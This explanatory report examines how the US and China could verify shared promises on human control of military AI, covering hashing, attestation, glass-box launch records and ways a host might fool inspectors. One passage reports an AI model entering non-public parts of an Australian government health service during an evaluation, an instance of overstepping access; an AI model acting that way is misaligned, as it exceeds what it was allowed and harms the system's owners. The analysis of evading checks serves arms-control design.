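# Verifying Shared Checks on Military AI Between Countries With Incompatible Systems

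## What has been promised on military AI, and what a shared check is

Military AI is the use of machine-learning systems by armed forces for tasks such as sorting intelligence, recommending targets and steering drones. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have made three sets of promises relevant to it. In November 2024 their presidents affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. After a meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026, a US cabinet member reported a further understanding that humans must take part in military decisions involving AI. None of these promises gives either country a way to check whether the other is keeping it.

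In arms control, verification means using evidence to establish whether a state is doing what it promised. For military AI, most of that evidence is inside computers. The two countries' forces use different chips and software, encrypt and record data differently, and keep most of the details secret, so an inspector from one country cannot establish compliance just by examining the other's system.

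### The promises as they stand

In Lima in 2024, Joe Biden, then US president, and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the September 2026 summit, describes this as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two governments had reached. They had held only one round of AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch because the US sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. The talks did not continue after the US administration changed.

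The clause is also narrow, because it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the software that may sift radar and satellite data beforehand. The United States has promised more on its own. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes the 2022 US commitment to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use, a commitment the Trump administration repeated in May 2026. Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, a human is in the loop when the weapon needs an operator to select and authorize specific targets. A human "on the loop" can stop the weapon, but it can act without that person's permission.

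Britain, France, Russia, India and Pakistan have each stated or endorsed a differently worded version of the principle. Russia objects to putting "meaningful human control" and similar phrases into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear states on how to apply or enforce the principle. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, says governments find it easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons but have made no formal commitment to renounce one. Both descriptions are accurate, because statements in summit readouts are not binding.

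New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor. It allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year. China was never a party to it, so the United States and China have no established practice of inspecting each other to build on.

The September 2026 agreement came out of Xi's state visit to Washington, and each government announced its own version. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue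 amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but Beijing's texts did not use it. Asked about the term, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China respects the American wording and that the parties can keep seeking consensus as the technology develops, according to Xinhua's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026).

This may be only a dispute over labels, but it could matter to whoever has to use the channel. In ordinary technical usage, superintelligence means a system far beyond human ability, which does not describe an image classifier that mistakes a fishing boat for a warship. Whether such an error should be reported through the channel depends on whether Washington treats the new term as a synonym for the old one. Neither government has published a threshold for alerts. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert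 Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert.

The two accounts of the dialogue's agenda differ as well. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led on the subject for Washington, expected it to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over consequential decisions. China's public summary listed neither. In the readout of the leaders' talks on 24 September, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi called for joint work against the misuse of AI and for keeping AI under human control, without referring to armed forces. The two countries handled military matters separately. Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) lists the AI dialogue seventh among eight agreed outcomes and notes, outside the eight,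 that the two militaries will soon sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. The AI talks had begun that month as part of the trade negotiations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Trade and finance officials began the talks, but a check on military systems would need the consent of defence ministries.

The Shenzhen understanding has the weakest written record. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November 2026. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) covers an interview the next day in which Bessent described their agreement in three inconsistent ways. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" the technology makes, that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that neither country should start a "major military operation" unless a human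 takes part. A gun that automatically shoots down incoming rockets would break the first rule, since no human takes part in the decision to fire. The other two rules probably permit it, since one burst at one rocket is hardly a major operation. An inspector would have to know which rule applied before examining anything.

China's account includes none of the three. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi urged the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but it does not mention military decisions. The omission is weak evidence of disagreement, because governments choose what to publish and China had already called for all relevant weapons systems to stay under human control in a November 2025 white paper. Still, the public evidence that Xi made a specifically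 military promise rests on what the US Treasury secretary said on television. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

The two governments also disagree on where rules should come from. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Euronews reported that Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety (*Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). In September, a Chinese spokesperson had welcomed the bilateral dialogue but insisted on the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Two rivals can set up a shared check without a global regulator, but they need an agreed text, and the two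 governments have not published one since the Shenzhen meeting.

### Declaring, reassuring, monitoring, verifying

News reports tend to run together four things that do different work.

A declaration is a statement of policy or intention. It costs little, and it gives other governments a sentence to hold the speaker to.

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or advance notice of a missile test, that reduces misunderstanding without limiting anyone's forces. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classifies the September agreements as confidence-building measures. Lonergan points out that they include no enforcement or verification and would neither restrain AI development nor change the balance of power between the two countries. Their use is to make accidental escalation less likely.

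Monitoring means gathering information about what the other side does, with or without its help. A satellite that photographs missile silos is monitoring them. Verification also means judging whether the other side has followed a rule. Under New START, inspectors could pick a missile, count the warheads on it and compare the count with the number the host had declared.

The gap between monitoring and verification is wide for AI. A satellite can show that a country has built a large data centre, but not whether an officer approved a strike. Even a complete electronic log of the strike would not settle that question until both governments had agreed on what counts as approval.

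Under this classification, the Lima clause and the Shenzhen understanding are declarations, while the dialogue, the incident channel and the planned military memorandum are confidence-building measures. The Chinese-language news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reported in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) that, before Shenzhen, Bessent also hoped to exchange norms for testing large models. That exchange would be another confidence-building measure, and would become verification only if one side could confirm that the other had run the tests and what the results were. The two governments have not agreed to any monitoring or verification, and specialists dispute how much of either is achievable.

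### The layers of a national stack

A check has to examine something specific, and "China's military AI" or "America's military AI" is too vague. It helps to break the national stack into its parts, meaning everything one country's military AI runs on: chips, low-level software, model, application, data links and command procedures.

Suppose a system proposes targets from drone video. A data link carries the video to a command post. There, an application, the program the staff use, splits the video into frames and passes them to a model, a mathematical function trained to recognize, say, vehicles. Low-level software translates the function into instructions for a particular chip, which does the arithmetic. The application shows the result to an officer, and command procedures determine whether that officer may act on it or must ask a superior.

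A model's weights are the numbers that training leaves in it. Together with the model's code, they determine what it computes. Inference is running the trained model on an input to get an output. For example, a toy model with weights 0.8 and −0.3 that receives the inputs 2 and 1 computes 0.8 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.3. If the application flags every score above 1, the officer sees a flag. If the second weight is changed to −0.7, the score drops to 0.9 and the officer sees no flag. Large models have billions of weights and many more steps, but a small alteration can still change what the system reports, and nobody watching the screen would see the alteration.

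The table gives an American and a Chinese example at each layer, with the difficulty that the mismatch causes.

| Layer | American example | Chinese example | Difficulty for a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia processors such as the H200 | Huawei's Ascend processors | Different chips may order and round the same arithmetic differently, so one model can give slightly different outputs on each. |
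| Low-level software | Nvidia's CUDA | Huawei's CANN | Code written for one does not run on the other, and a translated copy is a new program that needs checking in its turn. |
| Model | OpenAI's GPT models, mostly with secret weights | DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, many with published weights | A demand to see the weights costs one host a secret and may cost the other nothing. |
| Application | Palantir's Maven Smart System | No system with a comparable public record | Human approval may come at a different point in each program, so "approved" in one log need not mean the same in the other. |
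| Data links | Link 16, which NATO forces share | National links with unpublished formats | The two sides cannot line up their records of one event without a translation that both trust. |
| Command procedures | The president alone can order nuclear use | The Central Military Commission commands the armed forces | A rule written around one office does not locate the deciding human in the other chain of command. |

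For chips, low-level software and models, the examples are leading products of each country's civilian industry, because neither government publishes an inventory of what its armed forces run. The strongest public evidence concerns the American application layer. *Could military AI use be on the agenda* (Wang, 2026) reported in May that the United States had used AI more extensively in the Iran war than in any earlier conflict, and that its forces used Maven to gather and analyse data from many sources and to recommend possible operations. The Shenzhen understanding therefore seems to address a kind of system that is already used in war. Company announcements and procurement notices name further suppliers on both sides, but a supplier's name does not establish which version of a model runs in the field, or on which chips.

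Public evidence about China's chips concerns the country as a whole. Bessent said in November that the H200, which he called Nvidia's second-tier chip, was the most advanced that China could buy under licence, and that Chinese orders were few because China was building "their own chip stack". He also thought China was many years behind, though he is an interested party. For verification, how far behind China is matters less than whether the two countries' hardware is diverging. If Chinese buyers are turning away from American chips even where a licence is available, the two stacks will share less hardware over time, and a check that assumes the same processor on both sides will apply in fewer cases.

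### Fingerprints, signatures and attestations

Much of the technical work on checking AI systems relies on three tools from cryptography.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. A public algorithm turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length, commonly 256 bits, and changing a single weight produces a completely different string. If the hash of a model in June matches the one the host handed over in January, the file is the same. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights, which makes it attractive where the weights are secret. However, an inspector who already has a copy of a file can recognize its hash, so if the military uses an openly published model without modifying it, the hash reveals which model it is. American systems commonly use an algorithm called SHA-256, while China has a national standard called SM3, and the same file has a different hash under each.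 The parties would have to agree on one or record both.

A digital signature shows that the holder of a private key signed a particular message and that nobody has altered the message since. The signer computes the signature with the private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check it. A valid signature does not show that the message is true, because a government can also sign a false log.

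Attestation combines hashing and signing. When a suitably equipped device starts up, a protected component hashes the software the device is loading and signs the hash with a key built into the hardware. An inspector can then compare the signed hash with the hash of an approved version to check whether the device is running that version.

Attestation depends on the root of trust, the component or key that every later step assumes is trustworthy. An American inspector who receives an attestation from a Huawei chip has to believe that Huawei protected the key and left no way around it. For an Nvidia chip, a Chinese inspector has to trust Nvidia and the US government in the same way. Even a perfect attestation doesn't show how the model behaves, or whether the officer read its recommendation before approving it.

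### Two different tasks

Two jobs follow from the promises, and they need different things from the machines.

A shared check is a test or inspection whose result both governments accept as evidence, though neither controls the other's systems. The host is the state whose system is examined, and the inspector is the state or body that examines it. Technical papers call them the prover and the verifier. The inspector checks a specific claim about the host's system, such as that it cannot send a launch order unless a human enters a code. The parties can schedule the check and prepare for it over months, and the result can be as short as pass or fail. Its designers have to assume that the host may cheat and that the inspector may use the visit to spy.

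In a combined threat review, two or more governments examine the same warning, incident or danger and compare their assessments. There is no fixed host, because each side brings evidence and each may be at fault. They may have only hours to complete the review. It can be useful even if they reach different conclusions, as long as each learns what the other saw. Clocks, data formats and secrecy rules matter far more than matching chips, because each side must be able to compare the other's records with its own without revealing how its sensors work.

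A recent civilian case illustrates the difference between a threat review and a shared check. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the network had belonged to a rival's defence ministry, the urgent question would have been whether this was an attack. EconoTimes cites the analyst Christopher LaRoche's warning that Washington and Beijing lack shared criteria for when an incident calls for notice, so one side could mistake a technical event for a hostile act. Comparing the two sides' network logs that same day would be a threat review. If the state responsible then announced that it had replaced the model with a corrected version, its rival would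 want proof that the corrected version was now running, which only a shared check could supply.

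## Turning "a human decides" into something an inspector can observe

A shared check needs a claim that evidence could confirm or contradict, and the Shenzhen understanding does not yet contain one. In the version that is easiest to defend, the promise is "no major military action without a human decision", but neither government has said what makes an action major, when the decision is made, or what a person must do for the decision to count as theirs.

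### Why the promise cannot be checked as worded

A loosely worded limit lets a state achieve the banned result by a method the wording doesn't cover. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of poison gas in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*. Before the First World War, states had outlawed gas delivered by projectiles. Germany's first large chlorine attack, at Ypres, was technically permissible because its troops released the gas from canisters. The word "major" leaves a wider gap than "projectile" did, because a state could split one large strike into many small ones.

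"Decision" is no better defined. The Pentagon's definition of a human in the loop depends on an operator selecting the target. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) asked whether the operator must move a cursor onto the target or can just say "Go" when the screen offers only one. They also asked whether a conscious thought would be enough with a brain-computer interface.

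A human's presence can also add little to a decision. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes a command chain with no people in it until the last step, when software gives a national leader a confident recommendation. This technically keeps a human in the loop, but the leader knows only what the software has supplied.

The two governments may mean different things by the same phrase. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, points out that even within the United States the standard varies, with a human in the loop for nuclear use but only "appropriate levels of human judgment" over other weapons. The report also found that "nuclear command, control and communications" refers in China mainly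 to software and applications, while the American term covers the whole infrastructure for warning, planning and directing forces. An inspector mandated to examine "the command system" would therefore expect to see different things in each country.

Shared glossaries are a modest remedy. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2015, after several years of work led by China. In unofficial talks, American and Chinese experts have also worked on a bilingual glossary of AI terms. Such definitions matter for words like "automatic" (*zidong* in Chinese) and "autonomous" (*zizhu*). Gubrud and Altmann would exempt simple automatic devices such as proximity fuses from a ban on autonomous weapons. A treaty with that exemption works only if each term covers the same devices in both languages. Agreed definitions would not settle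 which actions need a human, and experts in unofficial talks cannot bind their governments.

### One promise, seven claims

Suppose both governments agree that launching any missile from a listed land-based battery is a major military action. The battery's software combines radar and satellite data and recommends targets, which a commander approves or refuses. The promise that a human decides then breaks down into smaller claims, some of which an outsider can test much more fully than others. This example and the two-minute minimum in the table are invented.

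| Claim | What an inspector could examine | What still rests on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The host has listed all its batteries of this type | Launchers at declared sites, satellite photographs | That no undeclared battery exists, unless intelligence finds one |
| Only two named posts can order a launch | Whether the console refuses an order without both officers' physical keys | That no second console exists and that the right people hold the keys |
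| The software cannot start a launch by itself | The firing unit's wiring and code, and the source of its commands | That the host changes nothing after the visit |
| The commander had at least two minutes | Time stamps on the recommendation and the approval | That the clocks were right |
| A record of the launch exists and nobody has altered it | The record's hash, deposited at the time | That the record was genuine when the host sealed it |
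| The commander saw more than the software's advice | A recording of what was on the screens | That the other information did not come from AI as well |
| The commander weighed the evidence and chose | Nothing direct | All of it |

The claims about equipment are the easiest to test. Inspectors cannot directly observe the commander's mind, which is what most people would take the promise to be about, but they can draw inferences from conduct, as courts do about intention. If a commander approves every recommendation within three seconds, that is fairly good evidence that the commander is not weighing them.

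The claim about what the commander saw deserves more attention than it gets in the summit language. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, lists the five functions of American nuclear command: managing forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making the decision and directing forces to carry it out. A promise that a human decides covers only the fourth, and Shanahan, a retired US general, warns that leaders may not know when AI has influenced the others. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems that serve nuclear command, and many ordinary military networks feed into them.

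In November 1979, somebody loaded a training tape into a working American warning computer, which produced a false alarm. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack, because a realistic tape contains the same data that a real attack would produce. Only someone with another source of information could have caught the mistake. For the missile battery, the negotiators would do better to require a named second source, such as a voice report from a radar crew, than to require "human judgment" in general.

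### What the software can trigger alone

In *AI Verification*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Mittelsteadt (2021) asked whether a machine contains AI and which functions that AI could command. He proposed opening only the parts relevant to those questions. Earlier writers had mostly assumed that an inspector would need to read all of a weapon's software, which no military would allow.

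The host divides the machine into subsystems and keeps most of them closed to inspectors, who assume that these closed parts, which Mittelsteadt calls quarantine zones, contain AI. The host opens a few others, called verification zones, and keeps secret technology out of them. In the missile battery, the firing unit and the commander's console would be open, while the targeting software, radar and communications stayed closed. The inspector traces every route by which a command can reach the firing unit. The battery fails the check if any route starts in a closed part, because AI could be sending the command. It passes if every route starts at the console and the console needs a person to operate it.

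Designers can make the tracing manageable by leaving out any wire between the closed parts and the firing unit, or by sending all traffic through a checkpoint, a short program that admits only listed commands from listed sources. Mittelsteadt also allows a mixed version, the "centaur checkpoint", which lets AI send target coordinates but blocks it from sending the command to fire. This would be convenient for engineers, but the two governments would have to settle whether it counts as a human decision if an officer decides whether to shoot and the software chooses the target.

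A cruder inspection looks only for AI chips. It exposes fewer secrets, but ordinary processors can also run AI, though more slowly, and Mittelsteadt recommends this inspection only as a first pass. It has become less useful since 2021 because many phone and laptop processors now include AI circuits, so an inspector who finds one learns little about what the machine does.

Mittelsteadt concedes that the approach has practical drawbacks. Existing weapons are too interconnected to divide neatly, checkpoints may slow them down, and an inspector who knows the firing unit's code also knows where to attack it. Militaries would probably have to build the separation into new equipment over many years.

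Proving that the fielded system is still the one inspected is a separate and harder problem. Lamberth and Scharre pointed out in 2023 that the host can update the software as soon as the inspectors leave, far more quickly than it could build a missile. Mittelsteadt had anticipated this and suggested keeping a hash of the inspected code, or fitting a sensor that learns the faint radio emissions of the approved software and reports any new pattern. In research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a similar method caught injected malware more than 99 percent of the time. Monitoring a weapon in the field would be harder, because chips age and radar jammers add noise. Lamberth and Scharre also warn that a legitimate update just before a conflict could set off the alarm and convince the other side that its rival was cheating.

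*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* goes further and calls any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command "fundamentally unverifiable". It argues that even on-site inspections would be of little use, because a determined cheat can disguise what a program is for. This is persuasive about the closed parts of the battery, where no inspector could show that AI has no influence on the advice. It is less persuasive about the firing unit, where the inspector only needs to know whether commands from the rest of the software can get through, whatever that software is for.

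### Evidence after the event

Gubrud and Altmann also considered it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon has no autonomous mode, since switching one on might take a single software setting. They proposed checking each use of force instead. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud (2014) wrote that a requirement for human control of each attack may be practical to verify even though a ban on autonomous weapons as such may not be.

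The scheme depends on a "glass box", a recorder whose hardware and software are open to everyone. Suppose the battery's software recommends a target at 14:02:10. The console records the data on the screens, a video of the commander's hands on the controls, and the identity codes stored in the officers' physical keys. At 14:04:25 the commander approves. The glass box computes a hash of the record and stores the hash with the time, while the host keeps the record. A second glass box on the launcher receives the hash and logs the launch at 14:04:31.

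Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically and collect the hashes and times, which would be useless to a spy. If a rival later alleges that the battery fired by itself, the host produces the record and the organisation hashes it again. If the new hash matches the one collected, the record has not been changed since it was first hashed. The times show that approval came 135 seconds after the recommendation and six seconds before the launch, so the two-minute rule was followed. If the launcher had logged the launch at 14:04:20, the approval could not have caused it. Gubrud and Altmann suggested keeping a short stretch of data from just before the command. A rule about thinking time would need a longer recording that starts when the recommendation appears.

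The scheme has a large advantage for two countries with incompatible systems because the inspector never runs the host's model or reads its code. It therefore makes no difference whose chips the battery uses. The parties need to agree only on the recorder, the clock, the hash algorithm and what a record must contain.

A matching hash, though, like a valid signature, does not prove that a record is true. A host could film an officer pressing a button that is connected to nothing. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove a command came from a particular person, and they offer the design as a first sketch. The second glass box makes staging harder, because the launcher must have been in contact with that console at that moment, but a hidden program could still have prompted both. The scheme also does not cover weapons that the host never registered. In a war, a host could claim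 that the enemy had destroyed the records, which would be hard to disprove.

Gubrud's follow-up article suggested adding random checks, in which the organisation opens a small quota of records without waiting for an accusation. These checks would make staging harder, since the host would have to fake every record well enough to survive inspection, but they would also expose more tactical information.

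Two limits are more basic. First, Gubrud and Altmann want the commander to have enough information to judge a target without relying on machine assessment or preprocessed data. Software like the American Maven system is built to do that processing, so an honest record of its normal use could be evidence of a violation. Second, a record opened after a dispute can deter a state that expects to face an inquiry, but it is of little use after a nuclear strike. Gubrud and Altmann say that strategic weapons may need stronger measures.

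### Changing the rule to fit the evidence

Lamberth and Scharre suggest avoiding most of these difficulties by regulating features that outsiders can see and that are hard to change, such as a weapon's size, range or payload, instead of its software. If states fear swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, because nobody can tell a "smart" one from a "dumb" one at a distance. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile, including those with conventional warheads, because the warheads were harder to verify.

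For the battery, the equivalent might be a ban on stationing such launchers within range of the other country's territory. Satellites could help to check compliance, and no inspector would need to open a cabinet. But the ban would not address human decisions, and it would forbid even batteries under perfect human control. Lamberth and Scharre's history also suggests that governments would resist it, since states rarely give up weapons that they find effective.

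They also suggest rules for visible behaviour, such as how an uncrewed warship must act near other vessels. A rival could check compliance by watching the ship, whatever algorithm was steering it. Such rules suit encounters at sea, but they would not cover AI inside nuclear command, which Lamberth and Scharre accept an adversary could probably not observe. A software update could also change a ship's behaviour overnight.

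Borrowing from nuclear power regulation, Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, suggest that states replace pledges of human control with a limit on the risk of an accidental nuclear launch, for example 1 in 10 million a year. They see no simple way to verify the pledges, and they doubt that the pledges make anyone safe, because operators may trust a machine too much or too little.

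The calculation combines the odds of successive failures. Suppose that an AI warning system falsely reports an attack once in 100 years, that backup systems miss the error once in 1,000 times, and that officers then miss it once in 10. If the failures are independent, the yearly risk is 1/100 × 1/1,000 × 1/10, or 1 in a million. That is ten times the limit, so the designers would have to remove the AI or improve the safeguards. These inputs are made up, and real ones would be hard to get. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that the method handles human and organisational failures poorly. A rival would also have to trust the host's figures, which come from inside its most secret systems. The threshold is more useful for a government examining its own forces than for a shared check.

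### Distinguishability and integration

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use two properties of a technology to explain why visible features are attractive, and these properties also help in choosing what to inspect. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. An inspector needs closer access to detect cheating when distinguishability is low, and close access exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement when integration is high.

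Long-range ballistic missiles are distinctive and have few uses, which made them comparatively easy to limit. Nuclear technology is harder to sort into peaceful and military uses, but it occupies few facilities, so states have tolerated intrusive inspections there. Warships are found throughout a navy, but battleships look different from cargo vessels, so states could count them without searching the shipyards. Drones and cyber weapons are both widespread and hard to sort into peaceful and military uses. Among the 24 technologies that Vaynman and Volpe compared, states failed to reach agreements on almost all of those in this "dead zone".

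Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone too, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Military purchasing supports their view. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* lists partnerships between Anduril and OpenAI, Palantir and Microsoft, and Lockheed Martin and Meta. An inspector who examined a model from one of these partnerships might be looking at the supplier's main commercial product. Large training clusters are easier to find because they need power, cooling and thousands of chips, but an article in War on the Rocks notes that the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products and military programmes.

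Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. Leading states and companies would form a "cartel" to enforce standards for military systems, such as verifiable watermarks, distinct hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies would join to keep access to government contracts. But armed forces buy commercial AI because it is cheap and improves quickly, and the plan works against those advantages. It would also need Chinese and American suppliers to adopt common markings while their hardware is becoming less alike.

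A less ambitious approach applies the two properties to parts of a weapon. The same reasoning holds for the promise about human decisions, which distinguishes a launch that a person ordered from one that software started. The battery's targeting model is in the dead zone because its purpose is hard to read from its code, and close inspection would reveal how the host finds targets of every kind. The firing unit does one job, and an inspector can trace the route of a launch command through it. Checking the firing unit therefore requires less access and reveals less, which is a good reason to start there even though it covers only part of the promise.

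### A measurement that worked

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 raised a similar problem with missiles. It banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which had a longer range. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the two missiles as externally identical. Help Net Security says only that they had an identical first stage, which is closer to the truth. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and the treaty's term for such stages is "outwardly similar". The resemblance mattered because the missiles travelled in closed canisters, so an inspector could not see whether an SS-25 canister held an SS-20.

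Inspectors settled the question with neutron detectors. Nuclear warheads emit neutrons, which pass through the canister wall. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so their readings differed. The inspector did not have to open the canister or learn how the warheads worked. The treaty did not require either side to destroy warheads, so the neutrons were only a stand-in for the type of missile. They were a good stand-in because the difference followed from how each side had built and armed its missiles, and experts from both countries could check the instrument.

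Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent of the neutron count. Researchers are trying to read a model's purpose from its internal workings, but the results are not yet conclusive enough for experts in general to accept. That is a fair judgement for a whole model, but the firing unit allows a test closer to the neutron count. An inspector could take out the commander's key, have the software recommend a launch, and measure whether any current reaches the missile's igniter. A reading of zero would be physical evidence that both sides' engineers could reproduce. It would cover only the commands tried that day, however, and a host that had hidden a code to bypass the key would not send it during the visit.

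## Showing which AI system was checked and that the same one is in service

A host can update its software as soon as the inspectors leave. A test of the missile battery therefore remains useful only if the inspectors can link the result to a specific set of files and show that the equipment in the field still runs them.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the same need for AI models in general: the code and weights evaluated must be the ones the country deploys. The usual way to show this has five steps, each of which leaves something unproved.

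### From the tested files to the fielded machine

Suppose the battery's targeting model has 70 billion weights, which fill 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the inspectors have just tested it. The host hashes each file of weights and code, lists the file names and hashes, and hashes the list. The result is a 64-character string that identifies those exact files. The string does not show what the model does, and it shows that the machine used those files in the test only if the inspectors watched the host hash the copy they had tested.

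Engineers often round a model's weights to fewer digits so that it fits on a smaller chip. The rounded copy has a different hash, though the host may regard it as the same model. The inspectors therefore have to test the version built for the battery, because the laboratory version's hash would not match that of any system in the field.

The two governments then exchange hashes. Each entry in their shared ledger gives the hash, the version, the date and the type of equipment, and each government keeps a full copy of the ledger. If the host worries that its rival will recognize the hash of an openly published model, it can add a long random number to the list before hashing it, provided the battery uses the same number when it reports. After the exchange, the host cannot swap in another file and claim to have registered that one. But the ledger does not show that the registered model is in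 use, so the host could register a cautious model and field an aggressive one.

Attestation is meant to close that gap. When the battery's computer starts, a protected component sets a running value R to zero. Each program hashes the next one before starting it, and the component folds the new hash h into the running value:

R(new) = H(R(old) ‖ h)

Here H is the hash algorithm and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The final value depends on every item loaded and on the order of loading. The inspector sends the computer a fresh random number, and the component signs that number together with the final value, so the host cannot replay an old answer. Ordinary products do this for low-level software, but including the model's weights requires extra code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious version in which the chip signs a certificate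 that ties an output to a specific model and specific inputs. Developers have already released a limited form of this version as open-source software.

A valid answer shows what the computer loaded when it started, but not whether something later altered the program in memory or whether the computer that answered is the one wired to the launcher.

The inspector then uses the expected hashes in the ledger to work out what the final value should be, and compares it with the value in the chip's signed answer. The inspector also checks the signing key against a certificate from the chip's manufacturer. A mismatch in the values could mean cheating, a security patch or a corrupted disk, and the comparison alone cannot show which. The two governments would therefore need a procedure for explaining mismatches well before they needed one for penalties.

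The last step is to repeat these checks after every update. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that an accurate audit of an AI company can become misleading within days or weeks, as models, surrounding software and users' habits change. It recommends that findings state their assumptions and expire automatically when those assumptions fail. For the battery, a new hash would cancel the old test result. Computing the hash takes minutes, but repeating the tests could take months. The parties might allow a shorter set of tests for small patches, but they would have to define "small". The number of changed bytes is a poor guide because one altered weight can reverse a recommendation.

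The timing of patch notices is also a problem. If the host announces a security patch before installing it, its rival learns that the version in the field has a vulnerability, but if it waits until afterwards, the ledger is wrong until the notice arrives. Notice within a few days after installation is probably better, since a short error in the ledger does less harm than making the host reluctant to patch its battery.

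### What lies outside the hash

A hash covers only the files it was computed from, and many other things affect how the system behaves. In the toy model described earlier, the application flagged every score above 1, so a vehicle that scored 0.9 raised no flag. If the host lowers the threshold to 0.8, the officer sees a flag for that vehicle, even though the weights and their hash have not changed.

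Systems built on language models have more of these changeable parts. One is the prompt, the written instructions the model receives with its data. Adding one sentence that tells the model to treat any vessel without a transponder as hostile could change its recommendations across a whole sea. Many systems also retrieve documents while they work, such as the previous night's intelligence summaries, and other programs filter the model's output before an officer sees it. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors," in which an auditor examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole system.

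The ledger can include the parts that stay fixed. The threshold, the standing prompt and the filters are all files, so the host can hash them with the rest. This makes the system somewhat less flexible for the host, because a unit that rewords its prompt during an exercise will cause a mismatch. Live data cannot go into the ledger, because the radar picture changes every second. The parties can only record such data as it arrives and hash the record, as the glass box does for the commander's console.

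Even if the weights match exactly, the host can influence the model's output by choosing its inputs. How much this matters depends on the system. An image classifier on a small drone has few inputs apart from its camera. When a language model summarizes reports in a command post, the prompt and the reports may affect its advice more than any change to the weights.

### Keys and standards from two countries

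The methods described so far work only if the inspector trusts the signature, and therefore the manufacturer that certified the chip's key. Baker and colleagues explain that the manufacturer usually also decides which low-level software the chip can start. Nvidia and Huawei have both built or announced chips with this kind of protected computing. Each inspector distrusts the other country's chipmaker and has reason to distrust its certificates too, because Beijing or Washington could order the company to certify a false key.

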